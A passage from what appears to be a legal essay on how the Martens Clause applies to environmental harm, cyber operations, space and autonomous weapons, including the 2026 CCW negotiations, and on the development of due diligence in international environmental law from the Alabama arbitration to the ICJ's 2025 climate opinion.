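Lawyers have extended the clause to fields that Martens could not have had in mind. In 2022 the ILC applied it to the environment in a set of 27 principles on environmental protection in relation to armed conflict. Principle 12 repeats the clause from Protocol I but substitutes "the environment" for civilians and combatants. Treaty law leaves a gap here. Fleck observes in *The Martens Clause and Environmental Protection in Relation to Armed Conflicts* that the treaty rules for international wars prohibit only damage so extreme that it has not yet occurred, and that the law for civil wars contains no such treaty rules. However, the principles are not binding in themselves, and "humanity" is an odd measure of harm to a forest or a river unless people also depend on it.

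In cyber operations, the clause has mostly served as a reminder that wartime operations do not take place in a legal vacuum. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, cites it for this point. The ICRC also invokes the clause in its position paper on cyber operations during armed conflict, and Rob thinks this could be taken as support for one of the broader readings.

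The three readings of the clause would lead a court to ask different questions in a dispute about data. The law of war prohibits attacks on civilian "objects", and most of the Tallinn experts thought that data did not yet count as an object. Suppose an army's AI agent erases a country's land registry during a war without damaging any equipment. On the reminder reading, the injured state must find a customary rule that protects data. A judge who follows Cassese could interpret "object" to include civilian records that people need to keep their homes. A judge who follows Shahabuddeen could ask whether the erasure is contrary to public conscience, without interpreting "object" at all. The interpretive argument seems the most promising of the three, because the court would be applying a recognised rule whose scope is uncertain.

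The argument that the Martens Clause applies to fighting in space rests more on inference than on precedent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to follow international law in space, and the ICJ's reasoning about weapons of the future contains no exception for weapons in orbit. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not expressly ban conventional weapons that destroy satellites. Before blowing up a military satellite, a state would already have to weigh the expected harm to civilians under the ordinary rules. The clause might support including the harm from debris that could disable civilian satellites years later. No international court has yet decided such a case.

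### No direct application in peacetime

All of these extensions depend on an armed conflict. The clause places no direct duty on a civilian AI developer that trains and releases a model in peacetime, or on the government that supervises the developer. If an army later uses the model to choose targets in a war, the clause applies to that use. The company's executives could face prosecution if they took part in war crimes, as Krupp's did, but the charges would have to rest on established crimes, not on public conscience alone.

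The legal idea of humanity also applies in peacetime. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ listed "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war" among the principles that bound Albania. Shahabuddeen took this as proof that such considerations can create obligations by themselves. But Albania's failure was specific. It must have known about the mines in its waters and did not warn the approaching ships. The Court also relied on a state's duty concerning the use of its territory, which is much easier to apply to a government that hosts AI developers in peacetime than an appeal to humanity.

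## The Martens Clause and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2013, campaigners and some governments have invoked the Martens Clause against these weapons. This is the most sustained attempt so far to use the clause against an AI technology.

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a valley for six hours and destroy any armoured vehicle it finds. An officer has chosen the valley and the type of target, but nobody approves the individual attacks. The drone may kill soldiers, and it may also kill a farmer whose tractor it mistakes for a tank. No treaty deals specifically with such a drone.

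### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic set out the case at length in a 2018 report. Human Rights Watch was not neutral, since it had co-founded and was then coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The report is about "fully autonomous weapons", which select and engage targets without "meaningful human control".

Human Rights Watch concludes that the Martens Clause applies to autonomous weapons because they are a case "not covered" by treaty. Humanitarian law already requires every attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but these rules are general, and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen a machine that decides when to use force. Human Rights Watch doubts that the clause is merely a reminder of customary law, because the words about humanity and conscience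 would then be redundant. It does not otherwise choose between interpretations of the clause, and claims only that states must at least take humanity and conscience into account.

The report then interprets the principles of humanity as requiring humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity. Humane treatment depends on compassion, and on the judgement to see when an attacker could capture someone instead of killing them. A machine cannot feel compassion, and the report expresses doubt that programmers could give it the necessary judgement. The report expresses similar doubt about proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, which lawyers usually test by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. It adds that most people have an innate resistance to killing, which a machine would lack.

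Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, distinguished between whether a machine can target properly and whether it should hold the power of life and death even if it can. Human Rights Watch argues that it should not, because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it ends and so violates its victim's dignity by treating them as an object.

Some of these arguments have aged better than others. The doubts about judgement were a forecast about technology that assumed weapons would run on "pre-programmed algorithms". Modern AI systems learn from data and can handle many situations that nobody programmed them for. This does not prove that a drone could weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but it makes the forecast a poor basis for a permanent ban. The comparison with human soldiers also overstates how reliably compassion restrains them,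 since the men who went from house to house killing civilians in Ahmići were capable of compassion too.

The argument from dignity does not depend on how good the technology gets, but it seems to condemn weapons that are lawful today. A crew that shells a position on a map, like an autonomous weapon, does not consider the individuals there. A defender of the argument can answer that a person at least decided on that particular attack. But an officer who sends an autonomous drone into a valley also makes a decision, so the disagreement is about how specific a human decision must be.

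### Polls, letters and governments

Human Rights Watch relies on the opinions of the public and of governments to show what public conscience demands. The four polls it cites are those by the American political scientist Charli Carpenter, the Open Robotics Initiative and the polling company Ipsos, and a national survey in Belgium.

| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
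| Carpenter, 2013 | Americans | The "trend toward using" fully autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
| Open Robotics Initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | Developing and using lethal autonomous weapons | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people from 25 countries | Using autonomous weapons, after a note that the UN was reviewing their "strategic, legal and moral implications" | 56% opposed |
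| Belgian survey, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | Whether Belgium should support efforts to ban the weapons | 60% in favour, 23% against |

The majorities are consistent but modest. In Carpenter's poll, opposition was strongest among active-duty military personnel, at 73%, though they were probably a small part of a national sample. In the 2015 survey, 34% of respondents rejected the weapons because they thought humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The other 22 points of opposition came from people with different reasons, such as unreliability or the risk that the weapons would spread. Some of them might accept the weapons if engineering improved or export rules were tightened. Human Rights Watch itself warns that wording can influence poll answers and that those answers may not come from moral reflection.

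In a survey experiment published in 2016, another American political scientist, Michael Horowitz, found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when told that other countries were developing them, or that using them would protect American troops. This suggests that much of the opposition is a judgement about harms and benefits. It does not show that the moral objection is insincere, because people may also excuse torture in an invented emergency and still think it wrong. But given this result, "dictates" is a strong word for what the polls measured.

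The four polls also asked about weapons that, according to the 2018 report, did not yet exist. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have since appeared in a few conflicts. Public opinion may have hardened against such weapons as a result, or people may have got used to the idea.

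Human Rights Watch puts more weight on experts, who have usually thought about the subject for longer. In 2014, more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners called research on autonomous weapons "unconscionable", and more than 160 religious leaders called for a ban. By June 2018, more than 3,500 scientists had signed an open letter supporting a ban. Google's DeepMind told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that a ban was the best way to prevent the harm.

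These letters show how strongly some people feel, but they are poor evidence of how many agree, because people who don't object to a weapon seldom organise petitions about it. The reasons given are also not all moral. The scientists' letter warned of an arms race and of weapons that would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Companies can also reverse their positions, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

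Governments were divided over autonomous weapons. By 2018, 26 states supported a ban, and more than 100 wanted a legally binding instrument of some kind. The African Group of states called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" to let machines decide who lives or dies. The United States had replied to such arguments in 2015 that the Martens Clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, "much less a weapon that does not currently exist", though it accepted that humanity and conscience were relevant to a moral discussion.

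Only 26 states supported a ban, so Human Rights Watch relied on a wider agreement that humans must control the use of force, a need stressed by almost every state that spoke at a meeting in April 2018. The report treats a requirement of human control as effectively the same as a ban on weapons without it. That is true under its own definition, but governments could mean something much looser by "control". A state could say the drone in the valley was under human control because an officer set its target type, area and time limit.

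### What existing law leaves for the clause

The report concludes that only a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of autonomous weapons would satisfy the Martens Clause. It argues that limits on where armies may use them are inadequate, because enemy soldiers also have dignity and because weapons spread to people who ignore limits.

This conclusion leaves unclear whether the clause already prohibits these weapons, in which case a treaty would only confirm the prohibition, or is instead a reason to negotiate one. Human Rights Watch writes that the weapons would "contravene" the clause, but it asks states for new law to "eliminate any uncertainty".

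Its best precedent fits the more modest claim. In 1995 states agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind soldiers, before such weapons were in general use. The ICRC had appealed to the "conscience of humanity" during the campaign, and the European Parliament later condemned deliberate blinding in the words of the clause. Moral revulsion helped to produce the protocol, but the protocol is what binds armies. Blinding lasers were also a narrow category that armies could give up without losing much. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature that engineers can add to drones, missiles, ships and vehicles, and the leading military powers want it.

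The main legal objection is that existing law leaves no gap to fill. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said humanitarian law applies fully to weapons using AI. He saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions and thought such weapons could even reduce the harm of war. He considered human control important but thought each state should decide what form it takes.

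This objection is too broad if it means that the clause never applies where a general rule does. The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters covers every weapon, so the clause would never apply to a dispute about weapons, and the ICJ would have had no reason to cite it in the nuclear weapons case.

But the objection does limit what the clause can add. If the drone cannot tell tanks from tractors, the existing rules already prohibit sending it into a valley where people farm. The clause could change the result only for a drone that meets every existing rule and still kills without a human decision about the particular attack. Arguments about poor judgement would not apply to that drone, so a prohibition would have to rest on dignity and public conscience alone.

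A narrower use of the clause seems easier to defend because it relies on a duty that states already accept. The ICRC argued in 2018 that humanitarian law requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make certain judgements themselves. The existing rules do not settle how close to the attack, in time and place, those people must be when they make them. A lawyer could invoke the principles of humanity to argue that the officer responsible must know the actual surroundings of the attack. A weapon that searches a valley for six hours might fail that test if refugees could enter partway through, while one that searches an empty road for ten minutes might pass. This argument would leave many autonomous weapons lawful.

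The other objection is that nobody can measure public conscience. If lawyers measure it by governments' views, it is hard to distinguish from the evidence for customary law, and the states that want the weapons can object. Polls avoid that problem but leave open how large a majority must be, in which countries, and what happens when opinion changes. Combining the sources, as Human Rights Watch does, helps only when they agree. In 2018 polls and government statements both showed concern about the weapons, but they differed on a ban, which a majority of Belgians wanted and most governments had not asked for.

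The Martens Clause is vague, but it can still have clear cases. Deliberately blinding soldiers is probably one, because even governments able to do it came to condemn it. Autonomous weapons are not currently a clear case.

### The clause in the UN draft

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to write the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed states that wanted a treaty to work on the same text as states that did not.

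The Martens Clause appears almost in full in the *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS).

The Martens Clause's position in the draft limits its importance. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, reserved the section containing the clause for existing humanitarian law and put the duties specific to autonomous weapons in the next section. There he also separated legal obligations from ethical ones, which is nearly the opposite of what campaigners want from the clause.

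The prohibitions in the draft all come from ordinary humanitarian law, and none of them bans a weapon for offending humanity or public conscience. States may not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other systems, the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, among other measures. The draft mentions ethical considerations only when it says that commanders should give them "due regard".

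The draft's definition of an autonomous weapon also weakens the argument that requiring human control amounts to a ban. It covers a system that identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target parameters. States can therefore keep such a weapon and meet the requirement of control by restricting its use. The drone in the valley might be lawful if its operators shortened the search and could switch it off in time.

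The group finished its work in Geneva in the first week of September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair removed a paragraph telling states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The American delegate wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle.

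Turkey went further the next day. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that the elements created no new obligations. Turkey accepted even the paragraphs containing "must" only as far as they reflected its existing duties, and did not accept that they were settled customary law. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported two days later that the text was not yet public. The Martens paragraph may not have survived. The chair did not mention it when he went through the main changes on 3 September, but Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

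The Martens Clause has been in the preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 1980, so repeating it in the report committed nobody to anything new. In 2015 Russia called the clause an integral part of customary law, but it still sees no need for new prohibitions. Turkey's statement is the bigger obstacle to citing the report as proof that states now regard autonomous weapons as unlawful.

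### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to a review conference of all the CCW's parties, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft had grown. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) described a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

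The ICRC (2026) considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Under these rules, an army could not send an autonomous drone to hunt soldiers on foot, but it might still send one after tanks. The proposal is narrower than the 2018 ban and comes closest to turning the dignity argument into a workable rule, although it would not protect the crew inside a tank.

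Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The proposal failed, and the talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries had backed adopting legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether any new rules will be legally binding.

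Russia was the most obstructive. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and The News International describes delegates arguing for hours overnight about a few words. The United States had been fairly constructive about the experts' text in September, but ABC News reports that it also wants more freedom to develop the weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

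The Martens Clause has given opponents of autonomous weapons legal terms for a moral objection and a reason to negotiate. Even the United States accepted the clause as relevant to the moral debate, but states have not accepted it as a prohibition. It is hard to say how much of the pressure for a treaty comes from the clause, because governments that want one also worry about accountability, an arms race and a lower threshold for war. More than 100 states wanted a binding instrument in 2018, so the number of supporters has barely changed in eight years, although the 2018 and current figures are not strictly comparable.

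Some observers and former military officials now suggest that states should prepare to negotiate outside the CCW, where a single government cannot block a treaty. That is how states banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined it, but it would give a future court much firmer evidence of public conscience than an opinion poll.

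## Due diligence as built in disputes over environmental harm

Due diligence has been more useful in court than the Martens Clause. Judges have used it in peacetime to decide disputes about private companies, the best known of which concerned smoke, rivers and factories. Over about 90 years, courts and the ILC turned a vague duty to be careful into a test with recognisable parts. Anyone who wants to apply due diligence to AI will probably start from that test.

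### The *Alabama* and the smelter at Trail

The term "due diligence" is older than environmental law. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, traces it to a dispute over British neutrality in the American Civil War. A shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. The American minister in London warned the British government, but the papers on the case lay for days with a law officer who had fallen ill, and the ship sailed in July 1862. It captured more than 60 vessels. In an 1871 treaty, Britain agreed to let arbitrators judge whether it had shown "due diligence" as a neutral state. A year later, the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships.

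The arbitrators held that a neutral government must take care "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the warring sides. They also rejected Britain's excuse that its own laws gave it too little power to stop the ship. On that reasoning, a government cannot use its own lack of legislation as a defence.

The Trail Smelter arbitration extended this line of cases to pollution. A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail in British Columbia, about 11 kilometres north of the American border, and in the 1920s built two chimneys more than 120 metres high. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to the end of 1931 and to send the rest of the dispute to arbitration.

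In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000. In its final award of 1941, it held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided that the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution, so they relied partly on US Supreme Court judgments in disputes between American states. They also required the smelter from then on to track the gas with instruments and keep to hourly sulphur limits that varied with the season and the weather.

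The case established that a state can be held responsible for harm from a private plant that it merely allows to operate. It also set a threshold that excluded minor fumes, and introduced an early form of continuing supervision. But the tribunal never asked whether Canada had been careful, because Canada had already agreed to pay and the arbitrators only had to measure the damage and prevent more of it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the award as a statement of due diligence. That fairly describes the award's influence, but the award's wording is closer to an obligation of result.

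### What Albania must have known

The *Corfu Channel* case added the missing element of knowledge. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but Britain argued that Albania must at least have known about them.

In 1949, the ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about the mines in the Corfu Channel and had done nothing to warn the ships, although it had time. The Court refused to presume that a state knows about everything that happens in its territory. It inferred Albania's knowledge from the close watch Albania had kept on the channel and from naval experts' report that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines so near the coast.

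UNIDIR derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action could prevent or reduce it. The second condition was easy to satisfy because Albania could have issued a warning with almost no effort. Judges have a harder task when the only effective measure is to close a factory.

The Court's use of "knowingly" also left open whether a government is responsible only for what it actually knows. If so, a government that keeps no watch would benefit from knowing less than Albania did.

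### The 2001 articles and the move from harm to risk

In 1978, the ILC began work on the harm that lawful activities, such as running a smelter, chemical plant or dam, cause abroad. In 2001, it adopted 19 articles on preventing such harm. They apply to activities that risk causing significant harm in another state through their physical consequences.

Article 3 requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. The remaining articles specify many of these measures. The state must require prior authorisation, base its decision on an assessment of the risk, notify the states likely to suffer harm, and consult them about preventive measures if they ask. It must also prepare for emergencies and immediately report any that occur.

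The Trail case dealt with damage that had already occurred, whereas under the ILC's articles a state can be at fault for licensing a plant carelessly even while the plant is running safely. The ILC also lowered the threshold of harm. Its commentary defines "significant" harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. The articles' definition of risk covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm.

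The General Assembly commended the articles to governments in 2007, but they never became a treaty, so they bind states only as far as they reflect custom. Article 3 probably reflects custom, but this is less clear for the detailed notification timetable, which gives the other state six months to reply.

### Pulp Mills and the duty to assess

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay, and a 1975 treaty requires each country to tell a joint commission about works that might affect it. In the 2000s Uruguay authorised two large pulp mills on its bank. Only one was built, and a Finnish company opened it in November 2007. Argentina asked the ICJ to have the mill dismantled, arguing that Uruguay had bypassed the commission and that the mill polluted the river.

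The Court decided in April 2010, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by authorising the mills before informing the commission. By eleven votes to three, it found that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river itself, because Argentina had not proved the pollution. The mill stayed open and Uruguay paid no compensation. The Court considered its finding of a breach a sufficient remedy.

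Pulp Mills added more to the due diligence test than any earlier judgment. The Court held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment wherever a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. The state must have the assessment done before work begins and must monitor the effects for as long as the project lasts. The Court also held that due diligence requires states to adopt suitable rules and exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including administrative control over private operators.

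The Court required an assessment proportionate to the project but left its content to each state's own law. This is the rule's weak point, because it gives governments plenty of room to order a thin study.

In 2015 the ICJ applied the rule against Costa Rica, which had built a road along the San Juan River without first assessing how the road might affect Nicaragua. Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm, but Costa Rica had still breached its duty to assess. A state can therefore breach this duty even if no harm results, so the other state need not prove damage first.

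### The climate opinion of 2025

In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the ICJ what states must do about climate change. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 in the advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. It interpreted the climate treaties and also held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate system. Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that this duty binds the United States even outside the Paris Agreement.

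The Court described due diligence as a standard whose content depends on the situation and can change over time. Foster finds seven elements in its account of what the standard requires:

- appropriate measures, meaning laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that work in practice;
- scientific and technological information;
- relevant international rules and standards;
- the state's own capabilities;
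- the precautionary approach;
- an assessment of the risks;
- notification of other states and consultation with them.

Much of this came from earlier cases, but the Court clarified several points. States must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess risks, and new knowledge can raise the standard they must meet. The duty can cover an activity that is trivial by itself because of what it adds to the total harm. A state can also breach the duty by failing to limit private companies' emissions.

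Assessments must also cover downstream effects. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland took this to mean that a government deciding whether to license an oil field has to consider the emissions from burning the oil as well as those from drilling, since people produce fossil fuels in order to burn them.

However, the opinion is not directly binding, and the Court did not find any state in breach. How a state could prove a breach is a separate problem.

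### The working parts of the test

Suppose a private mining company stores toxic waste behind a dam on a river that flows into a neighbouring country. The dam bursts, and the waste poisons that country's water supply. Under the cases, a court has five things to check.

| Part of the test | Question about the dam | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction or control | Did the state have power over the dam, usually because it stood on its territory? | Trail Smelter, Corfu Channel |
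| Knowledge | Did the government know that the dam might fail, or should it have known? | Corfu Channel, widened later |
| Significant harm | Could a failure do real damage across the border? | Trail Smelter, 2001 articles |
| Measures within capacity | Did the government do what it reasonably could with the means it had? | 2001 articles, climate opinion |
| Continued vigilance | Did officials keep inspecting the dam after licensing it? | Pulp Mills |

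The knowledge requirement has changed most. If only actual knowledge counted, the government could protect itself by never sending an inspector. In the ILC's summer 2026 debate, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, argued that the duty has long included the vigilance people expect of good government in identifying risks, and that better technology raises what a state ought to know. The climate opinion supports this, since a government that must actively seek information cannot plead ignorance of what it would have found. But a state has a good defence if it inspected the dam properly and the owner had hidden the cracks well enough to deceive it.

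A state's capacity can raise or lower what due diligence requires of it. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys in 1995. The court asked whether Serbia had used "all means reasonably available", and placed weight on Serbia's unusual influence over the killers. It also rejected the excuse that a state's efforts would have failed anyway. A rich state with many engineers must do more about the dam than a poor one with few. According to Foster, even a less well-placed state must use all the means it has, and Oyarzábal wants the ILC to consider how other states should help it do so.

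Jurisdiction over a dam is easy to determine because the dam cannot move. The early cases tied due diligence to territory, and Oyarzábal doubts whether this approach fits harm that spreads through cyberspace or affects areas no state owns. The Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, addressed due diligence and sovereignty in a 2025 resolution without mentioning territory or borders.

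A state can pass every part of the test and the dam can still burst. In that case it has broken no obligation of conduct, and the neighbour may have to pay for its own clean-up, because due diligence was never designed to ensure that every victim is compensated. The ILC tried to soften this in 2006 with non-binding principles, which say that victims should receive prompt compensation and that the operator should be liable without proof of fault.

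### Why the standard rises with the risk

The *Alabama* arbitrators thought that greater danger called for greater care, and later bodies have agreed. The ILC wrote in its 2001 commentary that especially hazardous activities demand a much higher standard of care from the state. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) said that the supervising state's duty grows at each stage, because looking for minerals is usually less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it. Under the climate opinion, the standard depends on the probability and seriousness of the harm.

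There is a simple reason for this. A precaution costs money or stops people doing something useful, so its cost needs to bear some relation to the harm that it avoids. American lawyers know one version as the Hand formula, after a judge who used it in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year and a failure would cost the neighbour €2 billion. The expected loss is €2 million a year, so the government should require a safety measure that would remove the risk for €1.5 million a year. If a city then grows up downstream and the possible loss rises to €20 billion, measures costing up to €20 million a year become reasonable, although the dam itself has not changed.

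No international court has adopted this formula, and it is too simple to use alone. It treats deaths and permanent damage as sums of money, and it cannot be applied when the probability of harm is unknown, which is when precaution becomes relevant. But it explains why the same legal standard can require only an annual visit to a small quarry but permanent monitoring of a large dam.

In the climate opinion, the ICJ called the standard of due diligence "stringent". ITLOS had used the same word in its May 2024 climate opinion, citing the high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the sea. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights spoke of an enhanced standard. Subedi (2025) writes in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* that the ICJ appears to have raised due diligence from a fairly soft principle to a powerful standard for judging states.

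It is less clear what "stringent" adds in practice. Ridings notes that neither the ICJ nor ITLOS explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not.

The most natural reading of "stringent" seems to be that it refers to the upper end of the sliding scale. The Court had said that care must rise with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and the harm from climate change is both likely and serious. On this reading, the word doesn't create a separate, stricter rule, but it does narrow governments' discretion. The Paris Agreement lets each state set its own climate targets, and many governments took that as freedom to choose. The Court held that states must use due diligence in setting them, so that the targets together are capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Ridings concludes that nobody can any longer call due diligence "all things to all people".

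The Court could also rely on decades of scientific reports, accepted by governments, on how large the danger was and what would reduce it. A judge who applies a stringent standard to a risk that experts dispute will have much less to go on when judging a government's conduct.

### The no-harm rule, prevention and due diligence

Lawyers often use these three terms interchangeably, and the courts have added to the confusion. In Pulp Mills the ICJ said that the duty of prevention "has its origins in the due diligence" required of a state in its territory, which suggests that the rule derives from the standard. The General Assembly's question on climate, reproduced in CAUL OER Collective's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, listed "the duty of due diligence" and the principle of prevention separately. Ridings found that states also used the terms inconsistently and with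 overlapping meanings in their submissions.

Oyarzábal suggested a workable way to separate three concepts. The *no-harm rule* is the broad foundation. The *duty of prevention* is the version developed in environmental law, which has a threshold of significant harm and requires an impact assessment. *Due diligence* is the standard for judging whether a state has complied with that duty.

In the case of the dam, the no-harm rule is the basis for the neighbouring state's complaint about an event in another country. The duty of prevention requires the government to assess the dam and supervise it before anything goes wrong. Due diligence is the standard for judging whether two inspections a year were enough.

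An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, describes the customary no-harm rule as an obligation of conduct that courts assess by due diligence. On this reading, significant harm alone is not a breach, though the rule's name suggests it is. The Trail award is the main authority for the opposite view, but it rested on Canada's agreement to pay.

### A duty in itself, or only a measure of other duties

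The International Law Commission (ILC) took up due diligence as a separate topic in May 2025 and put Ridings, a member from New Zealand, in charge of it. The General Assembly took note of the decision that December in resolution 80/164. Ridings introduced her first report on 29 June 2026, members debated it from 30 June to 6 July, and she summed up on 7 July (International Law Commission, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin*, 2026). The report surveyed the material since the late nineteenth century and listed the questions to answer. The ILC has not yet adopted any text on the subject, and its next session opens in April 2027.

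The largest question is whether due diligence can bind a state by itself. Ridings observes in the summary of her lecture, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026), that scholars have moved in recent decades from treating it as a duty under customary international law to treating it as a standard attached to some other duty. Many governments, however, still cite the *Corfu Channel* formula as a duty in its own right, especially when they explain how international law applies to cyber operations. According to Oyarzábal, several states in the climate proceedings argued for a duty that extends beyond environmental harm and does not require the harm to be significant.

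Neil McDonald, the best-known sceptic, argued in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019) that international law contains no general duty of due diligence. In his view, lawyers should start from the particular rule that applies and ask whether it requires diligence, and how much. This makes a good deal of sense, because a duty to be careful is incomplete until someone says what the state must be careful about, and a court that skips that step can end up inventing the answer.

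In its 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, the ICJ expressly declined to set rules for other duties of prevention or to decide whether a general duty of prevention exists. In 2025, it applied that judgment's standard of "all means reasonably available" to greenhouse gases, but it did not announce a general duty.

The two positions may be closer than they appear. The *Corfu Channel* formula requires states not to let their territory be used for acts "contrary to the rights of other States", so even this supposedly free-standing duty applies only where an act infringes a right. McDonald could call the formula one more specific rule, with due diligence as its measure. The real disagreement is then about which rights count, which Ridings lists first among the unsolved problems. A state's right not to have its databases disrupted is open to dispute, unlike its right not to have its warships blown up.

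She also asks whether due diligence brings back the general requirement of fault that the ILC rejected in its 2001 rules on state responsibility. Under those rules, a state that breaks a rule is responsible whatever its state of mind. But a court cannot decide whether a government was diligent without asking whether it was careless. The usual answer is that carelessness belongs to the content of the particular rule, not to the general law of responsibility. Oyarzábal treats the distinction between conduct and result similarly. He argues that once a rule has fixed what care requires in a given context, taking that care is itself the result the state must achieve.

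Sceptics also question whether states behave as though the duty exists. Daniel Bodansky, an American environmental lawyer, argued in *Customary (and Not So Customary) International Environmental Law* (1995) that rules against transboundary harm reflect what states say more than what they do. Pollution crosses borders every day, yet few governments ever bring a claim. The objection is weaker if the duty is one of conduct, because much of that pollution involves no lack of care. It still has some force, though, because the case law consists of a handful of disputes over nearly a century, and two of the main authorities, the 2001 articles and the climate opinion, are not binding.

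### Whether the test can leave environmental law

Environmental and climate law have the most detailed practice on due diligence, so the ILC will be tempted to use them as a template for other fields. Oyarzábal warned his colleagues that some parts would carry over to other fields "only through distortion". He asked for a proper comparison between fields of law to identify which elements are shared and which are specific to one field.

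The International Law Association (ILA), a private body of lawyers, had earlier set up a study group to find out how far the different fields share an understanding of due diligence (French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). By Oyarzábal's account, the group ended because it lacked a method that worked across fields. This suggests that the comparison is difficult, but it does not prove that the fields have nothing in common.

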